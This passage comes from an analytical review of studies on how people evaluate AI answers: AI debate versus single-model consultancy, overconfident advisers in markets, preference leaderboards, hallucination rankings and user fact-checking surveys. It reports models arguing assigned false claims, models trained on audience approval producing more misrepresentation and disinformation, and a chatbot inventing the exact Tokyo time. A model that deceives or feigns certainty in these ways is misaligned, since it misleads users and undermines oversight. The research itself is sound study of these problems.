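It isn't clear how much of this was social pressure. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with a majority, while others said they had counted votes. On average, participants rated the AI's pushiness at only 1.1 to 1.6 out of 6. Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI more intelligent, switched more often, but only three of the 18 correlations were significant. Even without social pressure, a person who counts votes can be misled if five advisers repeat the same mistake.

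Two papers from 2024 had already suggested that conflicting answers can help readers. Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues, in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one or more passages that a language model had written in answer to a question. Inconsistencies between passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability but improved their comprehension, most clearly with two passages. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Omer Reingold, Judy Hanwen Shen and Aditi Talati asked people to identify deceptive reviews. Showing them an explanation for the opposite of the AI's verdict reduced overreliance on the AI without lowering overall accuracy.

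### A debate, round by round

Advisers on a panel don't answer one another's arguments. In a debate they do, and in theory this gives the side with the truth an advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. A debate ran as follows:

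1. The judge chose between two general statements, for example that humans have, or have not, managed to build aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound.
2. The judge chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The other said that the country funded research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable.
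3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in up to 100 words, without seeing the other's opening argument. The debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied to the idea of a ban with "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."
4. In two further rounds, each debater read the earlier arguments and responded.
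5. The judge chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

The researchers told participants not to consult outside sources. For comparison, they also ran consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. At the end, some debate judges answered a different question on the same topic, which tested whether they could apply what they had learned.

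| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 and 73 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 and 68 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 and 57 |

The gain on the debated question was statistically significant (p = .028), but the final score of 57.6% was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%. These judges had started below 50%, so some of the improvement might have come from answering a second time.

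How the judges changed their answers is better evidence that the debates helped. Of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer changed it (11%). If the judges had just been guessing again, they would have switched at similar rates in both directions. The rates were similar among the consultancy judges, with 16 of 39 moving from wrong to right (41%) and 18 of 41 from right to wrong (44%).

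Consultancy also raised judges' confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate. A fluent argument for one side made people surer, whether or not it was true. After a debate, confidence rose by 10 points and accuracy improved too. The more confident judges were then more likely to be right. Of all the judges who read a debate about the same question, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who gave a confidence of at least 75.

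Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, because the scores after the two kinds of debate were almost identical. The evidence for this is weak, because the 58.4% on related questions wasn't significantly better than guessing. The margin of error on the difference between the two scores also runs from about −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could have carried over fully or not at all. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

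### Several judges, and AI judges

In a study by Carro and colleagues, combining the opinions of several judges gave the highest scores. After 216 people had each read a debate, the researchers sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same one. The majority answer was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 63% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, the figures were 46% and 65%. Both gains were significant.

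Most of that improvement came from the debates rather than the voting. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would be right 65% of the time by majority vote. The researchers formed the groups from answers they already had, so the members never met. When people did discuss a debate in a chat room, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who talked with two AI models instead of other people didn't improve significantly either.

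If AI models could judge debates well, they could check far more answers than people can. The results below are for models that were not told beforehand what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
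| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could lead them to abandon correct answers. Gemma, a small open model, was no more accurate than a coin toss after the debate. Carro and colleagues think debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, but they didn't deliberately vary that gap, and people differ from AI judges in many other ways.

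AI judges also gave in to majorities. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers instructed each copy to hold either the true or the false general belief, then let the copies discuss the debate. Judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 26% of the time if they held the true belief, but adopted the right answer only 18% of the time if they held the false one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where the rates were 19% and 26%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, which may explain some of the improvement.

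### Debates about COVID-19 claims

People had little reason to care whether their first answer about supersonic flight was right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had firm views. The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges had mainstream beliefs about the disease and half had sceptical ones. They assessed, for example, the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, argued both sides in debates and one randomly assigned side in consultancy. Judges could ask questions in both formats.

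Each row below covers a little over 200 sessions.

| Judges and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the scores of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream judges' final scores were 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but about half of that difference arose because consultancy lowered their scores. Among sceptical judges, the 4.7-point difference between the two formats could be due to chance.

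Debate's clearest benefit was that fewer people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Mainstream judges did so in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The two formats were about equally good at correcting judges who began with a wrong answer. Sceptical judges changed their answers in similar ways in both formats, so debate didn't protect everyone equally.

Judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy, though still not well. Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. The debate judges were right 70.1% of the time, so they would have scored slightly better, at 0.21, by stating 70% confidence every time. Judges were most overconfident when they gave ratings above 80%, which are the ratings people would be most likely to act on.

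### Simple methods that brought no overall gain

In both sets of debates, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Most people who consult a chatbot, by contrast, get its best answer and usually have reason to think it will be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether two simple forms of help would improve people's judgement in that situation, and found no overall advantage for either.

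*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, gives full results for the method closest to a debate. In this experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban with help from GPT-3.5, which was right on 75% of the questions when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both possible answers, a single-turn debate. Everyone could then question the model freely.

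People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who didn't, but the planned tests showed no significant benefit from the arguments. Neither group beat the model on its own. The arguments made people follow the model's answer less, and an unplanned analysis showed that this helped on questions the model got wrong. But people who read both arguments had a worse Brier score (0.376 against 0.329), so the arguments didn't make their confidence more accurate.

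The other method gave people a list of questions meant to guide their research, with no debate. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers from GPT-4, 75% of which were right. They knew the answers were usually but not always correct, and they spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Copying all of GPT-4's answers would have given 75%.

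When GPT-4 was wrong, people often finished their research more confident in its answer than when they started. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. A beginner in a specialised field can easily fail to find the decisive fact and then take that failure as support for the answer. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions GPT-4 suggested on these items were likely to lead a beginner towards the right answer.

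These null results apply to a one-turn debate and a reading list. As Recchia and colleagues note, the results don't show that a longer exchange, in which the debaters expose each other's mistakes, would also fail. But they knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten a leading model that simply gave human judges its preferred answer and reasons.

### What the debaters know and the judge doesn't

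Earlier experiments had mixed results too, and Carro and colleagues connect the differences to what information the debaters and judges had. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about long texts. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate outperformed consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar set-up, and their human judges were up to 88% accurate. In a study led by Zachary Kenton the same year, AI judges that had the same information as the debaters didn't consistently do better with a debate than when they answered directly.

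Debate looks useful when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, because the judge has a lot to learn and the debaters can quote the evidence. The human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues also had a lot to learn, although no text was hidden from them. Few people know when Concorde entered service, so a debater who mentions the date can settle the question. The larger AI judges probably had this information already.

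What people already know can also make them look better at evaluating AI than they are. Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. They suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest.

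That strategy can work even if the person never scrutinizes the chatbot's arguments. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the chatbot is right on 60% of questions, regardless of which ones the person knows. Deferring to the chatbot on the remaining 70% gives a score of 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%, 12 points better than the chatbot alone. If the chatbot improves to 95%, the same strategy adds only 1.5 points to the chatbot's score, and the person still cannot detect its errors.

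### A comparison that flatters debate

The benefit of debate over consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. Results published by Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate by how much. When their consultant argued for the right answer, judges ended up right 84% of the time. When it argued for the wrong one, they were right 37% of the time. If a consultant argues for the right answer with probability a, the expected accuracy of its judges is therefore roughly

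0.84a + 0.37(1 − a).

If the consultant is right half the time (a = 0.5), this gives judges an accuracy of about 61%, well below the 70% they reached after debates. At a = 0.7 the two accuracies are equal. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, judges would reach about 79%, but they would reach 90% by agreeing with everything it said.

The estimate assumes that people would respond to a reliable adviser as they did to this one. They would probably trust a reliable adviser more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The estimate still shows why debate can beat consultancy in an experiment and yet be less useful than one good chatbot. Random assignment gives researchers enough wrong arguments to study how people resist them, but the results measure protection against a misleading adviser rather than the benefit to an ordinary user.

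### Assigned sides and chosen answers

In these debates, the researchers made sure that one side was right, but rival chatbots give their own answers and may both be wrong. A debater assigned a false answer may also be less convincing than a chatbot that has made a mistake. Carro and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe.

In the earlier example of two models with shared errors, each right on 80% of questions, the models give the same answer on 79% of questions. Exactly one model is right on 16%, and the two give different wrong answers on the remaining 5%. Neither answer is correct in almost a quarter of their disagreements.

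A debate between the two models could identify the right answer only in the 16% of cases where one of them has it. If the user then picked the right side as often as judges did after the debates about technology (58%) or COVID-19 (70%), the debate would lead them to the right answer in about 9% or 11% of all cases.

| What the user does | Share of final answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Always accepts the first chatbot's answer | 80% |
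| Picks the right side in 58% of cases where one is right | 81% |
| Picks the right side in 70% of cases where one is right | 83% |

The gain is small because the chatbots usually agree, and people are only moderately good at choosing between them when they don't. But the chatbots disagree on most of the questions the first one gets wrong. A user who checks the disputed answers against another source could correct many more of these errors than a user who tries to decide which chatbot argued better.

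Asking two chatbots the same question also leaves out most of what happens in a debate, because neither responds to the other and nobody points out that Concorde was already flying. The user could paste one chatbot's reply into the other and ask for objections, but when Gorbett and Jana had one small model judge another's answer, its verdicts were close to chance. Side-by-side answers are more like the panels Tsuchiya and Baba tested, where people were most easily misled when every adviser agreed. In the sessions Rahman and colleagues ran, paid participants spent about 11 minutes on each claim, using an interface that showed them both sides. A user at home would have to think to ask a second chatbot, and has the least reason to do so when the first one sounds sure.

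## How competition for users affects confidence and accuracy

Even users who never compare answers choose one chatbot over others. Companies compete for users and can win them by making answers more accurate or just by making them sound more certain. Much of the evidence on which approach wins customers comes from experiments with people who sell advice.

### Selling advice

Wake Forest University (2001) described experiments in which college students read fictional financial advisers' estimates of the chance that each of 24 fictional stocks would rise. Some advisers gave more extreme estimates than others, and two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone named this tendency the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more.

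The preference for extreme forecasts is partly reasonable when a stock can only rise or fall. If the stock rises, a forecast of 90% was closer to the truth than one of 60%, so extreme forecasts look impressive whenever they get the direction right.

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied how advisers behave when customers choose between them. Advisers competed to sell their advice in one experiment, and each had a single customer in another. They were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. In a third experiment, competition also drove overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

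*We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) and a 2009 New Scientist article, reproduced in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describe what appears to be the same research in more detail. Volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before choosing, they saw how each adviser had divided 100% probability among weight ranges, but not which ranges the adviser had picked. For example, one adviser might have put 70% on one ten-pound range and 15% on each adjacent range, while another put 100% on a single range.

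More confident advisers sold more advice from the start, and advisers responded by giving more precise, but not more accurate, answers in later rounds. This increase in precision disappeared when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice.

In the later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but the attraction of confidence outweighed this. One reason may be that a short record is weak evidence of accuracy, whereas buyers can see stated confidence before the first purchase. Suppose one adviser is right 70% of the time and another only half the time. After seven rounds, there is still about a 30% chance that the worse adviser has at least as many right answers as the better one.

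### When buyers can see who was right

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easily people could learn whether an adviser was right. They also asked participants to estimate people's weights from photographs, but assigned each participant one fictional adviser, so the experiments measured an adviser's influence rather than sales. Participants saw only the head and shoulders of the person in the photograph, and the researchers told them that the adviser had seen the whole body, which gave them a good reason to listen.

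In the first experiment, with 184 people, confident advisers were 95% sure on average and hesitant ones 30% sure. Accurate advisers gave the correct weight for each of the first five photographs, and inaccurate ones were wrong by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each one.

| Adviser | Average credibility rating |
|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | 4.00 |
| Accurate and hesitant | 3.67 |
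| Inaccurate and hesitant | 2.84 |
| Inaccurate and confident | 2.23 |

Confidence helped advisers who were right and hurt those who were wrong. How far people moved their own estimates towards the advice depended on accuracy, and confidence had no clear effect on it.

The second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, compared free feedback with no feedback and with feedback that participants had to buy for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect answer earned two tickets. The table shows how far people moved towards the advice, with 100% meaning they adopted it completely.

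| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | 82% | 53% |
| None | 93% | 60% | 77% | 79% |
| For one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When feedback was free, people followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and the difference in influence between confident and hesitant advisers could have been due to chance. Without feedback, people followed inaccurate advisers as closely as accurate ones and favored confident advisers over hesitant ones. Charging for feedback had nearly the same result as withholding it, because participants bought it only 22% of the times they could.

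People with a hesitant adviser needed feedback less but bought it more often, for 1.58 of the five photographs on average, compared with 0.63 for people with a confident adviser. Confidence therefore protected inaccurate advisers both by making their advice more persuasive and by discouraging people from checking it. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers moved estimates by 83% and hesitant ones by 42%. Among those who did buy it, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far estimates moved, although people who choose to check may also differ in other ways.

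Chatbot users are mostly in the second or third of these situations. A rough calculation shows how much feedback honesty needs in order to pay. Suppose two companies' chatbots are both wrong 30% of the time. One claims certainty and attracts 10% more customers, but 80% of customers who discover a confident error leave. The other admits doubt and loses only 40% of customers who discover an error. If customers discover a share v of all errors, each company's remaining customers after one question are

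certain: 1.1 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × v)

honest: 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 × v.

In this example, which uses invented figures, honesty keeps more customers only if v, the share of errors that customers discover, is above about 0.69. If customers discover one error in 20, the company that claims certainty ends up with 9% more customers, even though they punish its discovered errors twice as heavily. Repeated questions would give customers more chances to discover errors, but a penalty for overconfidence works only to the extent that customers notice it.

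### Doubt that doesn't lose customers

Customers don't always dislike uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*) ran 12 experiments with a total of 17,615 people. Participants predicted sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences, then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in an American football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In most experiments, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the forecast, and accurate predictions earned a bonus.

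In 11 of the 12 experiments, people who saw the range followed the advice more, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Neither the width of the range nor information about the adviser's past performance changed this pattern. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a forecaster who admits the future is uncertain may be more believable, and that people whose own guess falls outside the range learn that their guess may be unreasonable, which gives them reason to defer.

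These results are compatible with Radzevick and Moore's because the two studies offered people different choices. Gaertig and Simmons showed people an adviser's estimate and asked them to choose between the adviser and themselves. In Radzevick and Moore's market experiment, buyers chose between rival sellers and could see only how sure each one was, so the sellers differed mainly in confidence. A company could therefore make its own users more willing to follow advice by showing uncertainty, but lose new users to a rival that sounds surer.

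How an adviser expresses doubt may also matter. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, an article about earlier experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, reports that people rated confident advisers above unconfident ones. But they generally didn't mark down advice that itself contained uncertainty, such as a probability or a range. An adviser can, for example, say confidently that there is a 60% chance of rain. This suggests that a chatbot would lose fewer customers by saying "between 30 and 60" than by saying "I'm not sure". But "I'm not sure" was the hedge that most clearly made people cautious in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, so the wording that keeps the most customers may not protect them best.

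Customers also differ in how they judge confidence. According to Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This effect disappears when the situation is highly certain, because an adviser then has good reason to be sure. If enough reflective users exist and know which products hedge honestly, one company could build a business on serving them, while others could continue to serve everyone else.

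### Advisers who don't respond to punishment

Radzevick and Moore blamed much of the problem on customers, who reward confidence and don't penalise errors enough. They wrote that customers are "getting what they paid for" (quoted in Van Zant, 2021, *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*). This suggests that better-informed customers would get more honest advice.

Van Zant tested that idea in four experiments and a survey of people who give advice professionally. Advisers expressed more overconfidence than people who made the same kind of judgement privately, even after recipients had punished them for it. They exaggerated on purpose when they knew that others would judge their competence and when looking competent benefited them. Self-deception and sincere attempts to help didn't explain the overconfidence. Van Zant suggests that exaggeration becomes a habit because confident people so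 often get ahead, and that advisers keep doing it even when it stops working.

A software company may adjust more quickly than a person, because it can test two versions of a chatbot on thousands of users and keep the more successful one. This could reduce overconfidence or increase it, depending on whether customers punish or reward it.

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, had participants make reports that evaluators later compared with the outcome. The participants wanted the evaluators to think them well informed, yet a large share of their reports were truthful even when a different report would have served them better. But the evaluators overreacted to whether a report turned out to be right. An evaluator who gives too much credit for a lucky guess makes guessing more attractive than accurately admitting doubt, much as right-or-wrong benchmarks do.

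### Models trained to win an audience

Human advisers may have scruples that limit exaggeration, but training a model to win customers reinforces whatever wins them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this kind of training affects truthfulness. Their models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

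The audience was simulated. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different characters, such as customers or voters. Training on a product, for example, worked like this:

1. The model wrote two sales pitches from the same product description.
2. Each simulated customer read both, wrote down some thoughts and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it.
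4. In a second version of the method, they also trained the model to predict the customers' thoughts, so that it could learn which parts of a pitch had appealed to them.

El and Zou did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then had simulated audiences choose between each trained model and its original version. They used GPT-4o to check the sales messages for misrepresentation and the messages in the other two tasks for disinformation. The results below are for the second version of the method.

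| Task and model | Contests the trained model won | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training raised the rate of misleading messages in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media also increased. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, reflects an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts.

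The results in the table are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests, because the summary pairs gains from one trained model with harms from another. For instance, the summary lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before. The 14.0% rise came from the other version of the method, which had a 5.9-point gain.

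Several of the increases are also small. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by about four pitches in 1,000. If each model wrote one message per test item, the clearest result is Qwen's rise in social media disinformation, at about four times its standard error, and most of the other changes are within one and a half standard errors of zero. The changes mostly point the same way, which is some evidence of a common cause, but audience approval and deception don't always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading, and Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading while winning almost no extra customers.

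In one check of the gains, people compared product descriptions by the trained and original Llama models. They preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its result with the simulated customers. This makes the sales gain more credible. It doesn't show that people preferred misleading descriptions in particular, since very few descriptions were misleading, and nobody tested whether buyers would have noticed the ones that were.

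The competition was also narrower than in a market. During training, each model's draft competed only against another draft from the same model, and nobody in the audience bought the product, so no disappointed buyers could tell others about it. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that such feedback could matter a great deal. The competition study also didn't measure stated confidence, so it supports the broader concern that a model optimised for approval can become less truthful without anyone intending it.

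### Voting between two anonymous answers

Preference leaderboards turn approval into a public ranking. A user types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The operator then estimates a strength s for each model, usually by assuming that

probability that A beats B = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)).

Models that beat strong opponents get higher ratings. Hiding the models' names removes the effect of a company's reputation, but the vote still depends on what the user can judge. A long answer with neat headings may win because it contains more information or just because it looks thorough.

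Operators can correct for this by adding the difference in length or formatting to the formula:

log odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ × (difference in length).

The estimate of γ measures how strongly length is associated with winning when the models are equally strong, and the adjusted strengths exclude that advantage. Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, introduced a correction for length and formatting in 2024. Such a correction does not adjust for any preference for certainty. It can also remove too much, because extra length sometimes makes an answer better.

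Correcting for certainty would be harder. The operator would have to measure how sure every answer sounds, and a model may sound surer because it knows more. Removing all the votes associated with certainty would penalise models for sounding sure when they are right. The operator would want to remove only the votes associated with unjustified certainty, which requires knowing which answers are right.

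Whether hedged answers lose such votes depends on how often voters recognise errors. Suppose two models always give the same answer, and 60% of their answers are right. One always sounds sure, while the other hedges on exactly the 40% that are wrong. When the answer is right, the vote is a coin toss. When it is wrong, voters who recognise the error choose the hedged version, and 60% of the others choose the surer one. If voters recognise a share k of the errors, the hedging model wins

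0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (k + 0.4 × (1 − k)) = 0.46 + 0.24k

of the votes. It loses overall unless voters recognise more than one error in six. This is the most favourable case for hedging, because the model never hedges a right answer. A real model would, and would need voters who recognised more errors.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that the people whose ratings companies use in training prefer certainty. According to the essay, these raters mark down answers that admit ignorance, so models learn to answer fluently whether or not they have the information. In one example, a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute, then admitted when challenged that it had no access to a clock.

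The mechanism is plausible, but the essay's evidence for it is mostly indirect. The essay cites a 2023 comparison in which evaluators preferred chatbots' answers to patients' questions over doctors' answers. That comparison didn't separately assess accuracy, so evaluators may have preferred the chatbots' answers because they were better, kinder or just longer. The essay also reports more relevant work from 2021, in which training that rewarded "I don't know" made models more truthful, but people found them less helpful. However, "I don't know" does help less than a correct answer, and raters have little reason to value it if they can't tell which questions the model would have got wrong.

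People prefer some hedged answers to others, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared MetaFaith with a simpler instruction. But both sets of answers contained hedges, so the comparison shows that the style of hedging matters, but not whether people would prefer a hedged answer to a confident one.

### After rankings began to penalise errors

Companies sometimes compete by promoting models that admit ignorance. In September 2025, OpenAI presented a small model's readiness to decline questions as an improvement on an older model, even though the older model was slightly more accurate. The market had recently been moving the other way, and by that August the chatbots NewsGuard tested had stopped declining questions altogether.

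The best net score on Artificial Analysis's ranking, which subtracts points for wrong answers, rose sharply in the ten months after the ranking launched in November 2025. The rise may be a response to the penalty, but a company can also raise its score just by building a more knowledgeable model. The table below therefore compares hallucination rates, which cover only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The figures are approximate because most come from rounded shares.

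| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 81% | GPT-5.5: 86% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 91% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 49% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus: 48% | Claude Fable 5.1: 69% (revised test) |

OpenAI's net score rose from −10 with GPT-5 to 20 with GPT-5.5, entirely because the newer model knew more answers. If GPT-5.5 had kept GPT-5's rate of wrong answers on the questions it didn't get right, its score would have been about 22. Google's improvement came entirely from declining more often, and the later Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only about 12% of the questions it didn't get right on the revised test. Anthropic's figures are weaker evidence because they come from different versions of the test and different model lines, but they don't suggest more caution.

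After the ranking began, Google clearly changed how often its models declined to answer, while OpenAI and Anthropic didn't become more cautious on this measure. The questions a more knowledgeable model gets wrong are also harder, which may make it harder for the model to detect what it doesn't know. That could explain some of the increase for OpenAI and Anthropic, though Google's models faced the same difficulty.

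Even Google's change doesn't prove that the ranking worked. Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared only a few months after the ranking began, so the company may have started the work earlier. Better training methods, complaints from business customers or fear of lawsuits could have had the same effect. A company could also train a model to follow the ranking's instruction to decline when unsure without making it more cautious with ordinary users. Stronger evidence would be a fall in wrong answers to questions without that instruction, among models from companies that publicised their position in the ranking but not among those from companies that ignored it.

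### Buyers who can test before they choose

Large organisations are better placed than individual users to reward accuracy. A hospital or law firm could test several products on past questions with known answers and sign a contract with the best. Collina and colleagues' theory gives its simplest guarantee for this kind of buyer. The buyer's situation also resembles the free-feedback condition in Sah and colleagues' experiment.

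Such a test is affordable for an organisation but not for most individuals. Suppose one product is wrong 5% of the time and another 8%. With n questions for each, the standard error of the difference between their observed error rates is

√((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / n).

If each product answered about 540 questions, the 3-point difference would be twice the standard error. Somewhat fewer would be enough if both products answered the same questions and tended to miss the same ones. That much testing can be worthwhile for a hospital, which would use the result in thousands of later decisions, but not for a patient with one question.

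Buyers also need to penalize errors when they compare models. On accuracy alone, the older model in OpenAI's comparison would win, despite its far higher error rate. A law firm that loses far more from an invented precedent than it gains from a quick answer should subtract a penalty for each error that reflects that difference. If the firm wants to use the product's stated confidence to decide which answers a lawyer should check, it should also test those confidence ratings, for example with the Brier score.

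Whether careful buyers protect other users depends on how companies sell their models. If everyone gets the same model, a company that reduces confident errors to win a hospital contract also reduces them for a teenager asking about homework. But companies can easily give the same model different instructions for different customers. They could then sell a cautious version to buyers who test it and a more confident version to users who choose based on their impressions.

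## How users and the public check AI answers

A hospital can test a chatbot on hundreds of past cases before it signs a contract, but most people have to judge each answer as it arrives, or hope that a journalist, a researcher or another user has caught and reported any error.

### What people say they do

In May 2025 Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month. They found that 94.7% said they checked its answers some of the time but not always, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. The first group could include both people who check one answer a month and people who check most of them, so the survey can't show what share of answers people check.

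The most common methods of checking an answer were searching online, looking at the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had written about the topic. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health or medical advice, and 77% thought so about legal matters. People seem to want to know when a chatbot is unsure, even if they don't think to ask, which is a reason to show uncertainty by default.

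Their main reasons for checking were to confirm the facts for themselves (58.5%) or before passing them on (52.2%). About 39% mentioned high stakes. Four in five had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, and 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge accuracy. But people can report only the errors they notice, and someone who misses most errors may feel just as confident.

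Pew Research Center found that a third of Americans who get news from chatbots find it hard to tell what is true, while 24% find it easy. About half at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. According to the EBU, BBC research found that just over a third of adults in Britain, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

Surveys like these probably overstate how often people check AI answers, because checking sounds responsible and people forget the answers they simply accepted. Even so, Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

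### What people do when researchers count the clicks

Recorded behaviour suggests that people check even less. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time, the highest rates of any chatbot tested. Users remained highly satisfied, even with a chatbot whose references were less accurate.

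Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked people's checking more closely. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with answers from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, three of them correct. One question was which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered Asian elephants, but the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Participants could check each answer by following the working links it included, clicking a button to search Google, or using any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

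Some people always checked the chatbot's answers, and others never did. Their existing trust in chatbots affected whether they checked more than anything about the particular answer. Some of those who always checked wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot, so they spent time checking answers that were right. People who wanted to check mostly looked somewhere other than the links in the chatbot's answers, which made up only 1% of the pages people visited that weren't AI tools.

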